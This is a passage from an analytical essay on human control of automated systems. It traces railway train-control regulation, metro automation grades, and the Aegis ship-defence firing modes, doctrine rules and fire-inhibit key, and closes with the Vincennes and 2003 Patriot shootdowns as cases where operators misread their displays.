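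In January 1924 the commission extended its order to 45 more railways and told 47 of the original 49 to equip a second division. Six months later it suspended the new order for 42 of the 45 added railways and allowed forestallers on simple train stops. According to *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924), the majority found that testimony now overwhelmingly favoured the forestaller. The two railways that used it had reported no harm to safety since 1914 and 1917, respectively.

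Commissioner Esch and two colleagues dissented. Esch wrote that a forestaller "nullifies the essential purpose of the automatic device" and would let drivers run past stop signals, which accident reports showed they often did. He pointed out that one of the railways' chief witnesses had called the forestaller desirable for operations but not for safety.

Commissioner McManamy, who voted with the majority, answered that drivers rarely disobeyed signals they had seen and understood. They usually missed signals because of fog, smoke, illness or distraction, and a driver who missed a signal would not operate the forestaller either, so the train would still stop. He warned that dual control of a heavy freight train on a slope "invites disaster". He noted that only 34 of the 172 collisions investigated between 1921 and 1923 resulted from failure to observe signals, and that 103 had happened on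 lines with no block signals.

McManamy and McChord disagreed mainly about whether a driver can press the control out of habit without taking in what the signal means. If that can happen, McChord's question was a good one. McManamy is right if drivers either see a signal and respond properly or do not see it at all. The evidence from the two railways could not settle this, because they had equipped only about 126 miles of line and serious collisions were rare. The Atlantic Coast Line fitted acknowledging levers on both the driver's and the fireman's sides of the cab to prevent "habitual or sub-conscious use", according to *Train Control Progress in 1925* (1926).

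### How far the railways carried out the orders

Only one railway without an earlier installation met the original deadline of January 1925. A year later, the first order still applied to 45 railways, and 24 of them had finished. The 45 railways planned to equip 7,769 miles of track in all. Fourteen chose speed control and 31 chose the simpler train stop, which the forestaller had made more attractive. The Delaware & Hudson sued, and a court upheld the commission's power but gave the railway two more years because the requirements had changed so much in July 1924.

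The railways raised the question of cost again in 1928. According to Railway Signaling's *Signal and Train Control Hearing Ends* (1928), their spokesman, R. H. Aishton, told the commission that they had invested about $324 million in safety over eight years, including $22.4 million on train control that the commission had ordered. He said that only ten passengers had died in train accidents in 1927, while 2,371 people had died at level crossings. An executive of the New Haven railway said it had no record of train control preventing an accident there. The level-crossing deaths are a strong argument for giving crossings priority, though safety equipment may have helped keep passenger deaths low.

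In November 1928 the commission decided to order no more train control for the time being. *The Year 1928 in Retrospect and the Outlook for 1929* describes the decision as a sign that the earlier orders had achieved their purpose of forcing development. But railways rarely went further on their own. According to the figures in *ICC Report on Signaling*, about 14,200 miles of American railway had train stops, train control or signals in the cab at the start of 1962, compared with about 104,500 miles with block signals.

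Workers opposed the devices for their own reasons. Williams writes that drivers wanted to preserve their reputation for unrivalled competence and saw train control as an accusation of carelessness. Signalmen feared for their jobs because some railways removed lineside signals where they installed train control. Williams also cites a union leader who said that most railways put the equipment on quiet lines, where it wouldn't interfere with busy traffic. If so, they technically complied with the order but gave up much of the safety benefit.

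### Britain and the Great Western Railway

A British government committee concluded in April 1922 that train control could have prevented or helped in 71 of 193 accidents from the previous ten years, or about 37 percent (*Train Control Approved by the British*, 1922). Signallers' mistakes had caused another 49, for which track circuits and similar equipment were a better remedy. Only three accidents specifically required speed control.

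The committee therefore recommended simple contact devices that acted at particular signals. They would apply the brakes fully at a stop signal, while at a distant signal the driver could release the brakes immediately. The committee rejected continuous control, in which the train receives a signal all the time, because it cost more and because a power failure could stop every train in the area. Speed control was poorly suited to British traffic, since a speed that was safe for a passenger train with brakes on every carriage would be dangerous when the same locomotive hauled a freight train with brakes only on the locomotive.

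The Great Western Railway had been using a similar system since 1906. Calvert (2004), in *The Great Western Railway Automatic Train Control*, explains that the company laid a steel ramp between the rails a quarter of a mile before most distant signals. If the signal was clear, the ramp carried a current and a bell rang in the cab. If the signal was at caution, the ramp carried no current, a siren sounded, and the brakes came on unless the driver operated a release. A flat battery or a broken wire had the same effect as a caution signal. No regulator ordered the company to install the system. It did so partly to save the cost of posting men along the line in fog, and by 1938 it had equipped all its main lines.

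Other British railways were much slower to adopt automatic train control. Hansard's *Automatic Train Control* records that the national system, which later replaced the Great Western's, was not ready for formal approval until 1956, four years after a collision at Harrow and Wealdstone killed 112 people. The national system also let drivers cancel its warnings. At Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, a driver cancelled a warning and passed a red signal, causing a collision that killed 31 people. Britain then added equipment that brakes trains at many red signals without letting the driver cancel. This supports McChord and Esch, although the danger of letting drivers cancel warnings became clear only after far more traffic than in the American tests of the 1920s.

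### Dixon and Council Bluffs

The Chicago & North Western chose continuous control. Its track sent signals to a display in the cab, which showed green or a combination of red and yellow. A mechanism on the locomotive enforced the speed limit. The lines in question had no lineside signals except at interlockings. In late 1942 the system failed twice in just over two months.

On 23 October, near Council Bluffs, Iowa, an express mail train ran into the back of a slow freight train at about 60 mph, injuring 11 people. The driver saw the freight train from about 1,200 feet away, but the cab display stayed green until the collision. The freight train was running on the express's time without written permission, because its crew had heard that the express was about an hour late. Its flagman was supposed to warn following trains with flares or flags but did not. He told investigators that he was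 relying on train control to slow the express, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Accident near Council Bluffs, Iowa* (1943).

On 26 December another express mail train hit a passenger train that had just left the station at Dixon, Illinois. Two railwaymen died and 35 people were injured. The system should have restricted the express from 13,835 feet away, more than two minutes' travel at its earlier speed of 70 mph. Instead, the fireman first saw the other train's lights at about 300 feet. The driver had slowed to about 50 mph by then, which covers 300 feet in about four seconds.

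Investigators never fully established why the equipment failed. In both accidents, magnetised wheels had produced stray voltages in the receiver, and the electrical equipment was too easily triggered. At Dixon, the shafts that drove the speed mechanism were broken, though perhaps only because of the crash. If they had broken earlier, the speed limit and the warning sounds would both have stopped working, and the driver would have had no sign of the failure. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Report in re Accident at Dixon, Ill* (1943) found that the railway had recorded 72 failures of this part in 12 years. None had caused an accident, which may be why the railway tolerated them.

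The commission recommended lineside signals as well as train control because a fault on the locomotive would not have affected the signals. It also wanted the railway to enforce its operating rules. The flagman at Council Bluffs, who dropped his own precaution, is a clear example of automation bias. The inventor who spoke in 1922 had considered whether drivers would become careless, but not whether other workers would.

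In 2008, after a commuter train driver missed a red signal in California and 25 people died, Congress required a modern form of train protection called positive train control. *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control* traces the law back to efforts that began in 1906. By the end of 2020, railways had the system working on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles where it was required. It enforces stop signals even if the driver is awake and has acknowledged a warning, which is much closer to Esch's position than to the 1924 compromise.

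### Fort Totten and the return to manual driving

From the day the Washington Metro opened in 1976, its trains accelerated, braked and stopped at stations automatically, while an operator in the cab worked the doors and could take over the driving.

On 22 June 2009 a train stopped short of Fort Totten station. The track circuit under it failed to detect the train, so the control system treated that part of the line as empty and let the next train, which was running automatically, approach at high speed. Its operator applied the emergency brake too late. She and eight passengers died, and dozens of people were injured.

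The National Transportation Safety Board traced the fault to electronic modules that produced a stray signal resembling the one from an empty track, so the relay stayed up when it should have dropped. Technicians had replaced part of the circuit five days earlier, and the circuit had been failing to detect trains since then. Most trains kept enough speed to roll out of the faulty section, but this one stopped inside it.

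A similar fault had occurred near Rosslyn in 2005, when operators saw trains ahead and braked just in time to avoid a collision. Metro's engineers then devised a better test for track circuits, but the board found that Metro had not made sure its technicians used it.

After the crash, Metro returned all its trains to manual driving. Operators now controlled acceleration and braking, but the speed limits still came from the same track circuits. If a circuit had again failed to detect a train, a manually driven train behind it would still have received too high a speed limit. Manual driving may have made operators more attentive, but removing the danger required replacing the suspect modules and monitoring the circuits for trains that disappeared from detection. Manual driving also made journeys rougher and slower, and operators sometimes overshot the platforms.

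Metro partly restored automatic operation on the Red Line in 2015, but this did not last. To bring it back, Metro had to upgrade equipment on trains and tracks, retrain its operators, run tests without passengers, rebuild confidence in its maintenance and satisfy the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent regulator set up after the crash. Automatic operation returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the other lines in the first half of 2025. The suspension had lasted about 15 years, far longer than it took to find the fault.

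### Metros without drivers

Railway engineers describe the division of work between staff and machines with five grades of automation:

| Grade | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | The driver runs the train by sight |
| 1 | The driver runs the train, and equipment brakes if necessary |
| 2 | The train runs and stops by itself, with a driver in the cab for doors, departures and emergencies |
| 3 | The train has no driver in the cab, but an attendant on board handles doors or emergencies |
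| 4 | The train runs without any staff on board |

Washington went from grade 2 to grade 1 and back. London's Docklands Light Railway has run at grade 3 since 1987, and Lille in France opened a grade 4 metro in 1983. In March 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 grade 4 lines in 42 cities, totalling 1,026 km, about 7 percent of the world's metro network. The total has grown considerably since then, with Riyadh alone opening 176 km of driverless metro between December 2024 and January 2025.

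These systems move trains as well as stopping them. Their builders made this easier by changing the railway. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep people and cars off the track, and many lines have doors along the platform edge. The trains are nearly identical and brake in the same way, which removes the British committee's main objection to speed control. Staff in a control room can stop trains and talk to passengers.

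Existing metros can also convert to full automation. Paris converted Line 1, which opened in 1900, by the end of 2012 and Line 4 by January 2024, installing platform doors and moving drivers to other work. Conversion is much harder where a union expects outright job losses, and easier where passenger numbers are growing and drivers are retiring.

### Why main lines still have drivers

Main lines have level crossings, trespassers, animals and fallen trees, and drivers seem the obvious protection against these. At high speed, however, they can do little. A train travelling at 125 mph (about 56 metres a second) and slowing by 0.7 metres a second every second needs more than 2 km to stop:

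56² ÷ (2 × 0.7) = 2,240 metres

Usually neither a driver nor a camera can see that far. Drivers matter more at lower speeds and after something has gone wrong, when they can inspect damage, warn other trains and look after passengers far from a station. Replacing them would therefore take more than good obstacle detection.

Main lines carry trains with different brakes and equipment, often run by several companies. A train company cannot fully automate its trains unless the track owner provides suitable signalling, and the track owner gains little until enough trains can use it. Partial automation is easier. Since 2018, trains on London's Thameslink route have been able to drive themselves through the busy central section, with a driver in the cab.

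Unions defend both jobs and safety, and it is often hard to tell which concern is stronger. In the United States they also have regulatory support, since a 2024 Federal Railroad Administration rule generally requires trains to have at least two crew members, not just a driver.

Driverless trains can run on open track. The mining company Rio Tinto has run long iron-ore trains without drivers in Western Australia since 2018, on a network of about 1,700 km that includes level crossings. But the area is remote, the trains are similar and carry no passengers, and Rio Tinto owns both the trains and the track, so it could automate the whole system without persuading other railways to change theirs.

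## The operating modes of the Aegis ship defence system

Unlike a train, which can be stopped, a warship under missile attack has no safe state. Its crew may lose the ship if they hold their fire, or kill people who were no threat if they shoot. Aegis, which connects the radar and weapons on more than 80 US Navy warships, can make this decision and fire by itself. The navy has had that ability since the 1980s, but captains normally leave automatic firing switched off.

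### Air attack and the radar horizon

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces automated air defence back to the waves of Japanese suicide attacks on the American fleet off Okinawa in 1945 and to the later threat of atomic bombing. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, writes that in the late 1950s a network called SAGE began turning radar reports into tracks, continuous records of an object's position and movement. Operators then ordered the attack. The navy started developing a smaller version for its ships in 1956. Aegis, first fielded in 1983, added an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle.

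Missiles that skim the sea leave a ship much less time than aircraft did. The curve of the Earth hides a low missile from the ship's radar until it is close. In normal weather, the radar can see it at a distance in kilometres of about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, this gives

4.12 × (4 + 2) ≈ 25 km

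Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 3 km away, and its interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, covers the other 22 km in about 73 seconds, so the time budget is 68 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second, or about Mach 3, the budget is 17 seconds. Establishing a radar track takes a few of those seconds, and a second shot would take several more. Real crews may have longer, because very fast missiles often fly higher and patrol aircraft can see beyond the ship's horizon.

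They may also have less. In early 2024 a missile fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, came within a nautical mile of the destroyer *Gravely*, which had to use its Phalanx gun, a last line of defence. An analyst quoted in the Navy Times article *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* suggested that the missile might have flown so low that the ship detected it late.

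### From detection to firing

The main Aegis radar can search the sky, follow more than 100 objects and guide missiles at the same time. A computer called Command and Decision sorts the tracks by position, course, speed, altitude and each aircraft's reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly military aircraft answer in code. If a track appears hostile, Aegis works out a firing solution, including which weapon to use and where it should meet the target. It can then launch a missile without human help, as Montgomery, a navy commander, explains in *Trust in the Machine* (2019), written for the Naval War College.

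Some interceptors also need a radar on the ship, called an illuminator, to light up the target in the last part of their flight. The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* lists three illuminators on a destroyer and four on a cruiser. If ten missiles arrive together, the ship has to schedule its shots so that an illuminator is free when each interceptor needs one. A computer is well suited to this scheduling, though illuminators are less of a bottleneck for newer interceptors that have their own radar seekers.

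The crew follow all this from the combat information centre, a dark room full of screens where 10 to 20 sailors are on watch. A tactical action officer leads them and can direct the ship in combat when the captain is elsewhere.

### The four modes

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings for engaging a target:

| Mode | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
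| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Choose the target, work through the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Also produces part of the firing solution | Complete the remaining steps and fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the engagement | Take a deliberate action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Carries out the whole engagement and fires at any track that meets set conditions | Nothing, but a person can stop it |

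The navy has not published exactly which steps separate Semi-Auto from Auto SM. Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop, as Manual and Semi-Auto do. Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop.

Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, had a crew demonstrate the modes for Scharre in a simulator. In Manual, the crew fired well under a minute after the target appeared. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. By these figures, a practised crew could deal manually with the slower missile in the example above, but probably not with the Mach 3 missile.

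Galluch was comfortable sailing for months without any automatic engagement rules switched on, and he thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. He worried that a watch team of ten or twelve might miss one if cruise missiles arrived from several directions while the team was also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and exchanging fire with patrol boats. Like the controllers in the FAA's plans for AERA, the team could handle any single problem but not all of them at once.

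### Rules written before the attack

The crew set these modes through doctrine statements, which are if-then rules entered in the Command and Decision computer. A rule can refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, identity, IFF reply and closest expected approach to the ship. An invented example might read:

*If an air track is inbound on a bearing between 040 and 120 degrees, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and not answering as a friend, engage it in Auto-Special.*

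Another rule could apply Auto SM to aircraft at the same time. A ship can therefore engage sea-skimming missiles from one direction fully automatically, while a person must approve every shot at anything else.

Writing the rules starts months before a deployment. A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission, the region and intelligence about the weapons the ship is likely to face, and recommends a set of rules to the captain, who approves them. Galluch told Scharre that the crew group the rules into packages. Some are for situations with time to examine each track, and others are for saturation, when there are too many threats to do so. The crew test how the rules overlap, and can then activate a whole package in seconds with one button.

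This lets the captain make many of the difficult judgments calmly and with advice, long before an attack. Scharre contrasts this with the army's Patriot air defence system, which in 2003 had only a handful of modes. Its designers had written the rules for those modes years earlier, and the soldiers at the consoles might not have understood the reasoning behind them. An Aegis captain has approved the ship's rules for that deployment, and so at least knows the reasons for them.

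A crew that knows each rule may still be unable to predict how the rules will work together. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that many of their doubts about the automatic mode came from not understanding how the rules interact. The operators also knew that the atmosphere and nearby coastlines can make a radar show false objects or miss real ones.

### The key

In every mode, a ship's missiles cannot launch unless someone has turned the key in the Fire Inhibit Switch to green, which makes the weapons live. When the key is at red or out of the switch, no voltage can reach the missiles, so a software error cannot fire them.

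The switch lets crews test their rules on real traffic. When a ship reaches a new region, the crew activate the rules with the key at red and see whether Aegis would fire at anything. If an airliner on its normal route triggers a rule, they can rewrite the rule.

In Galluch's demonstration of Auto-Special, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until the target appeared, turned it to green for the shot, and then turned it back. Scharre concluded that the crew respected the automation but did not trust it. Montgomery argues that the way the navy uses the switch in effect puts the human back in the loop. That is true if the officer turns the key only after seeing the target, because turning it then amounts to approving the shot. If the key is already at green when a raid begins, nobody approves the individual targets, so the crew are on the loop rather than in it.

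The crew can also destroy their own missile in flight, as they did in the last demonstration, which gives them more time to use their veto. If an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach a distant target, an officer has up to 20 more seconds to realise that the target is a mistake. At close range, the officer may have only two or three seconds.

### The captain's responsibility

Only the captain may activate the rules. The captain can delegate this power to the tactical action officer, but only in written orders. Galluch had 18 years' experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he took command of the destroyer *Ramage*. The officers Montgomery interviewed thought that a person should always make the decision to use lethal force, and that this person should be the commanding officer.

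Captains do not have to wait for permission from shore. According to a navy teaching slide, FAS's *FIGHTING DOCTRINE (Notebook)*, ships should take the tactical initiative and "inform superiors of the results", whereas the emphasis used to be on keeping superiors informed along the way. Letting captains act on their own avoids the kind of time-consuming conferences held in the American nuclear warning system.

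A captain who is asleep or on the bridge cannot personally decide on a shot within 17 seconds. Commander Jeremy Robertson, who commanded the destroyer *Carney* in the Red Sea, told reporters he needed "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers, his watch teams and his equipment, according to Task & Purpose. For the fastest threats, the captain exercises control mainly by choosing the rules, preparing the crew and deciding who may act.

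### Training and testing

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot's failures for the army, told Scharre that the navy had spent heavily on learning to use Aegis safely. He thought Aegis crews also had an advantage because they use the system every day, often in busy seas, and soon learn when they have misread something. Patriot crews mostly watched screens that showed little activity, and their exercises were too easy to test their skill. Bainbridge described this problem of skills fading without use, and the navy partly avoids it by keeping its operators busy.

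A former destroyer captain does not think this is enough. Speaking anonymously to Ziezulewicz (2025) for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, he called it "a miracle" if the same team stayed together from basic training to deployment, and said the systems the team relies on regularly break down.

Large raids are also difficult to test. In 2018 DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that recent versions of Aegis had performed as well as earlier ones in live firings against single missiles. Tests against harder attacks were still to come, so live firings had provided little evidence of how these versions would perform in the saturation attacks for which Auto-Special exists. Simulation can provide some of the missing evidence if its builders correctly predict how an enemy will attack.

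### When to switch on Auto-Special

Sheridan and Parasuraman's comparison of late and wrong actions also applies to automatic fire. Suppose that failing to stop a missile and shooting down a harmless aircraft would do equal harm. A crew that has to approve each shot would be too late for 40 percent of the real attacks, but would correctly hold fire on 80 percent of the harmless tracks that match the rule. Auto-Special is never late and fires at every match. If p is the share of matching tracks that are real attacks, Auto-Special does less harm when

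p × 0.4 > (1 − p) × 0.8

or when more than two-thirds of the matches are real. The percentages are invented, and the comparison leaves out the supervisor's chance to stop a shot. But it shows why the same rule can be reckless in peacetime, when almost every match is harmless, and sensible during a mass raid, when almost every match is a missile.

The most difficult case is a surprise attack in peacetime. Montgomery imagines the destroyer *Nitze* sailing past a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea with its key turned off and a human in the loop, as was standard practice. By the time the crew sound the alarm about incoming Mach 3 missiles, they have less than five seconds left, and the missiles hit the ship. She argues that relying on human judgment to make up for low trust in the machine becomes more dangerous as missiles get faster.

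Her scenario is a strong argument against assuming that there will always be time to approve a shot. It is a weaker argument for leaving Auto-Special on because, as she points out, an accidental launch in those waters could look like an American attack on China. The captain would have to choose between these dangers before the radar showed anything, based on intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Although the rules can be activated in seconds, the captain may need much longer to know that it is time to do so.

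### The Red Sea since 2023

On 19 October 2023, *Carney* shot down missiles and drones that the Houthis had launched from Yemen. This began the navy's longest series of air defence battles in decades. *Carney* alone carried out 51 engagements in six months. In Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, Robertson said that the whole process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" against ballistic missiles, and that his crew used pre-planned responses.

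Public accounts of these battles do not establish which modes the ships used. Nine to 20 seconds is too short for the manual sequence that Galluch's crew demonstrated, unless a crew in combat can work much faster. That time would fit Semi-Auto, Auto SM or a slow supervised use of Auto-Special. Ziezulewicz describes sailors approving firing orders, which suggests that people were in the loop for at least some shots. A "pre-planned response" could be a doctrine statement or a drill that sailors carry out by hand.

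Aegis chooses weapons as part of its ordinary work. In June 2025, the destroyer *Thomas Hudner* was helping to defend Israel when it hit an attack drone less than a mile away. A second drone behind the first was already too close for missiles. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) reports that the ship's combat system "decided" to use the deck gun, which hit the second drone with its third shot. "Decided" may refer only to the choice of weapon, and the operator may still have had to approve firing.

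The fighting has since grown more intense. Hlad (2026) reports in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* that the destroyer *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* fought off scores of Iranian missiles and drones over 40 days of combat, during a ten-month deployment that ended in September 2026. A crew might well use Auto-Special in such a campaign, but the number of missiles does not prove that this crew did.

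Experience in the Red Sea also shows that missiles are easier to describe in a rule than drones. An officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile from Yemen is easy to recognise by its origin and speed, while drones "just act like airplanes". Another said that he would normally assume an unknown track at 10,000 feet, heading for the carrier at 340 knots, was an American fighter. A drone might appear at the same range and bearing, only somewhat lower. It would be hard to separate the two with a rule based on speed and direction, so the case for automatic fire is much stronger for ballistic missiles than for drones. Crews also usually have more time to identify a drone because it flies more slowly.

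Rich Calabrese, who directed naval systems at Aegis's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, told The War Zone that Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously from the beginning. He said that engagements now happen so fast that there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop", and expected crews to rely more on automation and on being able to stop actions they disagree with. Lockheed sells that automation, so it has an interest in this view, but the fastest missiles do leave too little time for an operator to be in the loop.

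### Can a rule anticipate a battle?

The main objection to doctrine statements is that the people who write them cannot know what the battle will look like. Scharre points out that testing rules with the key at red shows only how they respond to peacetime traffic. In war, combinations arise that nobody has practised, and an enemy who finds a gap in the rules can keep using it until a person notices and closes it.

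A sound rule can also select the wrong target if the track data are wrong. When a drone and a friendly jet fly close together, the radar or the sailors can swap the two tracks, giving the jet the drone's identity. A rule against hostile drones would then select the jet. Sand and heat in the Red Sea also create false tracks that seem to approach the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that sailors delete these tracks so routinely that they "could end up dropping a missile".

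The navy says it keeps changing the rules. After *Carney*'s first battle, it set up a round-the-clock watch of experts to help the ships. Crews sent in radar data and their own accounts of each engagement, and analysts told them how to adjust their tactics and equipment. Some advice led to new Aegis software, which the *Abraham Lincoln* carrier group tried out before ships in the Middle East received it. In *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024), Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the work, said existing tactics were "solid" and needed changes only at the margins.

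This works well in a long campaign against an enemy whose methods change gradually, but less well in the first hour of a war against an enemy with unfamiliar weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that design largely fixes the conditions for meaningful oversight before a weapon enters service. Aegis is a partial counterexample, because its crews can rewrite their rules and the navy can update the software. But they can do this only because the designers made the rules adjustable and gave the crew a physical way to stop the weapons.

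People can misread an unfamiliar situation too, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* did in 1988 when they shot down an airliner. Because neither rules nor people are fully reliable, the navy combines rules, which do not get tired or overwhelmed, with people, who may notice when the rules no longer fit. A military that relied on the rules alone would have nobody to notice this.

The Pentagon has rejected at least one weapon partly for this reason. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack them by itself. It passed its tests, but Robert Work writes that defence leaders feared it would hit the wrong targets, especially on longer searches over larger areas. A radio link would have let a person intervene, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack, so the weapon never entered service.

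Scharre asked Galluch about an Aegis ship in Auto-Special with its key at green and nobody on board. It was the only question in four hours of conversation that Galluch could not answer immediately. He eventually said the navy would have to "build a little, test a little", and that it should expect an early accident like the one in 1988.

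## Operators in charge who still shot down the wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The captain made the decision and turned the firing key himself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, *Gettysburg*, shot down a fighter from the aircraft carrier it was protecting. Official investigators reconstructed what the operators in each case could see and how they misunderstood it.

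### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

*Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which Iran's air force also used. During the flight one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep another gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The airliner was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable on board.

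The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the sensor data that Aegis recorded. In the table, times are in Iranian time and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 miles away, just after take-off | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
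| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand in reply |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, the captain starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
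| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The airliner climbed the whole way. The altitude that its transponder reported agreed with the ship's radar.

The first mistake was identifying the airliner as an F-14. Any aircraft can answer an IFF challenge in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, yet the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the IFF equipment did not automatically follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the equipment remained set to receive replies from around Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried such a signal to the ship. The main Aegis computer never linked the military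 code to the airliner, but an operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large display.

The second mistake is harder to explain. The captain heard correct figures until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. By the end he was shouting. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect. The investigators also thought the coordinator might have confused distance with altitude, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. This is plausible because the airliner was at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away, so "twelve" would have described both its distance in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet. "Eleven, ten, nine" would then have been correct distances, but listeners could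 have thought the airliner was descending.

The large screens did not display live altitude, so Captain Will Rogers relied on the air warfare officer beside him. The officer had an altitude readout in front of him but did not consult it. He explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, since the officer accepted a colleague's report without checking it against the machine.

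Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last of these reports might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, because an aircraft 9 miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He gave more weight to the gun battle, the aircraft's course towards the ship and its failure to answer warnings.

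That silence was weak evidence. About half of the warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners do not use. The others went out on the civilian distress frequency, but the pilot was busy with the climb and with two control centres, and the investigators thought he probably wasn't listening. The ship's warnings also didn't include the airliner's IFF code, which would have told the pilot they were meant for him. American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, only two of them to airliners, so their crews had little experience of how airline pilots respond.

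The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a civilian flight. Their captain judged it harmless because of its course, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. His decision was easier because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. *Vincennes* had just taken command of *Sides*, but the investigators' timeline contains no message passing his judgment to Rogers.

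### Would more automation have saved Flight 655?

The investigators concluded that if Rogers had used only the data in Aegis's main computer, he "might not have engaged". This is the best evidence that more automation would have saved the airliner. It also supports Montgomery's warning against relying on human judgment to make up for distrust of the machine.

But if Aegis had been in charge of firing, the result would have depended on the rule in its computer. A rule that required a descent or a military IFF code would have spared the airliner. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within 20 miles and ignored warnings would have destroyed it sooner. At 380 knots, the airliner took about a minute and a half to fly from 20 miles to 10:

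10 ÷ 380 × 3,600 ≈ 95 seconds

Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, but then waited 95 seconds for better evidence. A system set to fire automatically at that range would have fired without the delay. Crowe also pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It could measure the airliner's height accurately without identifying the aircraft.

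The investigators wanted the navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way for the IFF equipment to follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These changes would use automation to check the crew's reports, which fits the evidence better than letting Aegis fire by itself.

### Patriot in 2003

The army's Patriot system protects forces on land from aircraft and missiles. In the late 1960s the Pentagon considered combining the Patriot and Aegis projects but found this impractical. According to Montgomery, the army and navy then developed very different training and doctrine for very similar machines. In 2003 Patriot could fire by itself while its crew supervised, and the crews relied heavily on its software to identify what they were looking at.

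On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide. They challenged the aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe), received no answer and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

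The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were much too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq might have, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The battery lacked some of the IFF codes it needed, and the Tornado's own IFF had probably failed. The crew's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor link to headquarters and no wider picture of the air traffic. They were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

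Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until the crew made them ready. On 2 April, according to Scharre's *Army of None*, a Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile, possibly because the signals of several Patriot radars had interfered with one another. An officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it launched two interceptors as soon as the launchers were ready. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

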